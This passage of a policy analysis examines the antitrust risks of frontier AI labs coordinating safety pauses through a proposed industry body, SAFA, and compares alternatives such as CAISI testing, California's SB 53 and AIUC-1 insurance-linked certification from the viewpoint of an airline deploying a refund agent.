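The danger for AI developers depends on what they promise one another. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, compares three ways of responding when a model fails a safety test:

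| Arrangement | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | Moderate, because one company's failure can still hold back another's product |
| All sign an agreement to pause | High, because a court might treat it as an automatic violation |

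By the same reasoning, a common form for reporting incidents should carry little risk, since it doesn't stop anyone from selling anything. A common pass mark carries more risk if the members promise not to release models that fail. SAFA's reported tasks are mostly lower-risk. Hassabis's essay goes further by proposing that the body be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company's lawyers can't count on it.

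SAFA may also have lost some legal protection when it lost federal oversight. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to apply antitrust law to fixed commissions because the SEC had the power to supervise them. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), it allowed an antitrust claim against the exchange for cutting off two dealers. The SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. A private SAFA's situation would be more like the second case.

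The first lawsuit came on 18 September, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They claim that the companies' leaders illegally agreed to slow down when they publicly supported Amodei's essay of 12 September. The suit concerns the slowdown rather than SAFA, and a court may well dismiss it, but it shows how quickly joint work on safety can lead to legal costs.

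Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations, while Altman said that the companies needn't wait for one. Washington's response has been cool:

- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both regulation and an exemption. He was giving his personal opinion, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.
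- Some senators had tried to put an exemption into the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports.
- By October the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", in the words of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

A testing standard may not need an antitrust exemption. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, the companies could describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The department issued several such letters during the Covid-19 pandemic so that medical suppliers could cooperate, according to ProMarket, a publication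 on competition policy. A letter doesn't rule out a later case, but makes one much less likely. It could also require the companies to exchange only security information and to avoid practices that shut out other companies, which would partly answer Gomez.

Congress could go further by extending a law that already limits damages for joint research, as Felstead suggests, though the law now excludes agreements to restrict output. The simplest course for the companies would be for SAFA to ask now for approval of its tests, reports and auditor certificates, and leave any coordinated slowdown to Congress.

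### What an airline would get from SAFA

SAFA is about models, and the airline is buying an agent. It would still get something from each of the reported tasks:

| Task | Use to the airline | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party tests before release | An outside check on the developer's claims about the model | Results with the builder's harness and the airline's refund policy |
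| Incident reports | Warnings about behaviour to test for, if the reports reach buyers | Ordinary mistakes, such as wrong refunds |
| Certified auditors | A list of qualified testers to hire | Testers who know refund work |

The airline might not get even this much, because a customer-service agent can often run on a smaller, cheaper model, and Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier. SAFA's auditors could then spend months testing a developer's best model but not the one that handles the airline's refunds.

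Developers and deployers disagree about what matters most. A developer worries about a rare catastrophe that could involve any of its customers, while an airline worries about a 2% error rate that would never appear in a national-security test. Deployers in different sectors don't share a position, and none of the reported plans mentions a seat for deployers on SAFA's board.

Giving SAFA responsibility for refunds as well would probably be a mistake. It already has enough work, since it can't yet define "frontier", and groups such as MLCommons are better placed to write tests for finished agents. SAFA could help deployers more easily by changing how it shares its work. It could publish each model's results in several harnesses, require developers to warn builders about serious incidents, and ask them to give builders early access during the 30-day review. The airline's builder could then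 find out whether the new model breaks the refund agent before losing access to the old one. Early access would increase the risk of leaks, so developers might limit it to builders with good security.

### Other routes to a common standard

SAFA isn't the only way to get competing firms to accept the same tests or rules. Government testing, state law and insurance each avoid some of its problems:

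| Route | What it covers | Who has to take part | Main gap for the airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements | Frontier models, mainly national-security risks | Developers that agree to | Doesn't test everyday work |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | Developers above a size threshold | Sets no common test or pass mark |
| AIUC-1 certification | Finished agents | Firms whose customers or insurers ask for it | Can't replace tests with the airline's own policy and data |

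In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Government testers have no product to sell and can use classified information, and developers can sign with the government without making an agreement with their rivals. But Nguyen and colleagues note that developers still grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time. Some members of SAFA's working group also doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up. CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that its director, Chris Fall, left in July. According to Kahn, the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.

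California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. Companies can't opt out of SB 53, which gives it an advantage over SAFA, and the revenue threshold protects small developers from much of the cost. But each developer still chooses its own tests and thresholds, so it can be impossible to compare two companies that both comply. The law also defines a catastrophe as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which an agent that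 handles refunds is unlikely to do.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, wrote the AIUC-1 standard for agents and links it to insurance. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society. An outside auditor checks the agent's controls, and testers try to make the agent fail, repeating the technical tests at least every quarter. AIUC-1 is therefore closer than SAFA to what the airline is buying.

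When a buyer requires certification, competitors need to agree on much less. If an airline tells three builders that it will buy only a certified agent, each builder can decide separately whether the contract is worth the cost of certification. No builder has to trust the other two or show them its results. Developers reach a common standard this way only if enough buyers ask for the same certificate, and a large bank or a government could do more than an airline to make that happen.

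Insurance gives the certifier a reason to be strict. Suppose an insurer charges $50,000 a year to cover an agent it expects to cause $30,000 in losses. If a careless audit misses a weakness and the losses are really $90,000, the insurer loses $40,000 a year before its other costs. A body that depends only on its members' fees faces no comparable penalty for passing a bad product. But an insurer new to the market may be lenient to win customers, and it has few past claims to estimate losses from. It can also protect itself by excluding the worst risks from the policy.

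The insurer's interests overlap only partly with those of the airline's customers. A passenger who receives someone else's booking details may sue, so the insurer will want the agent to pass a privacy test. But a passenger whom the agent wrongly refuses a $200 refund will usually give up, and no claim reaches the insurer, so the airline has to test for those refusals itself.
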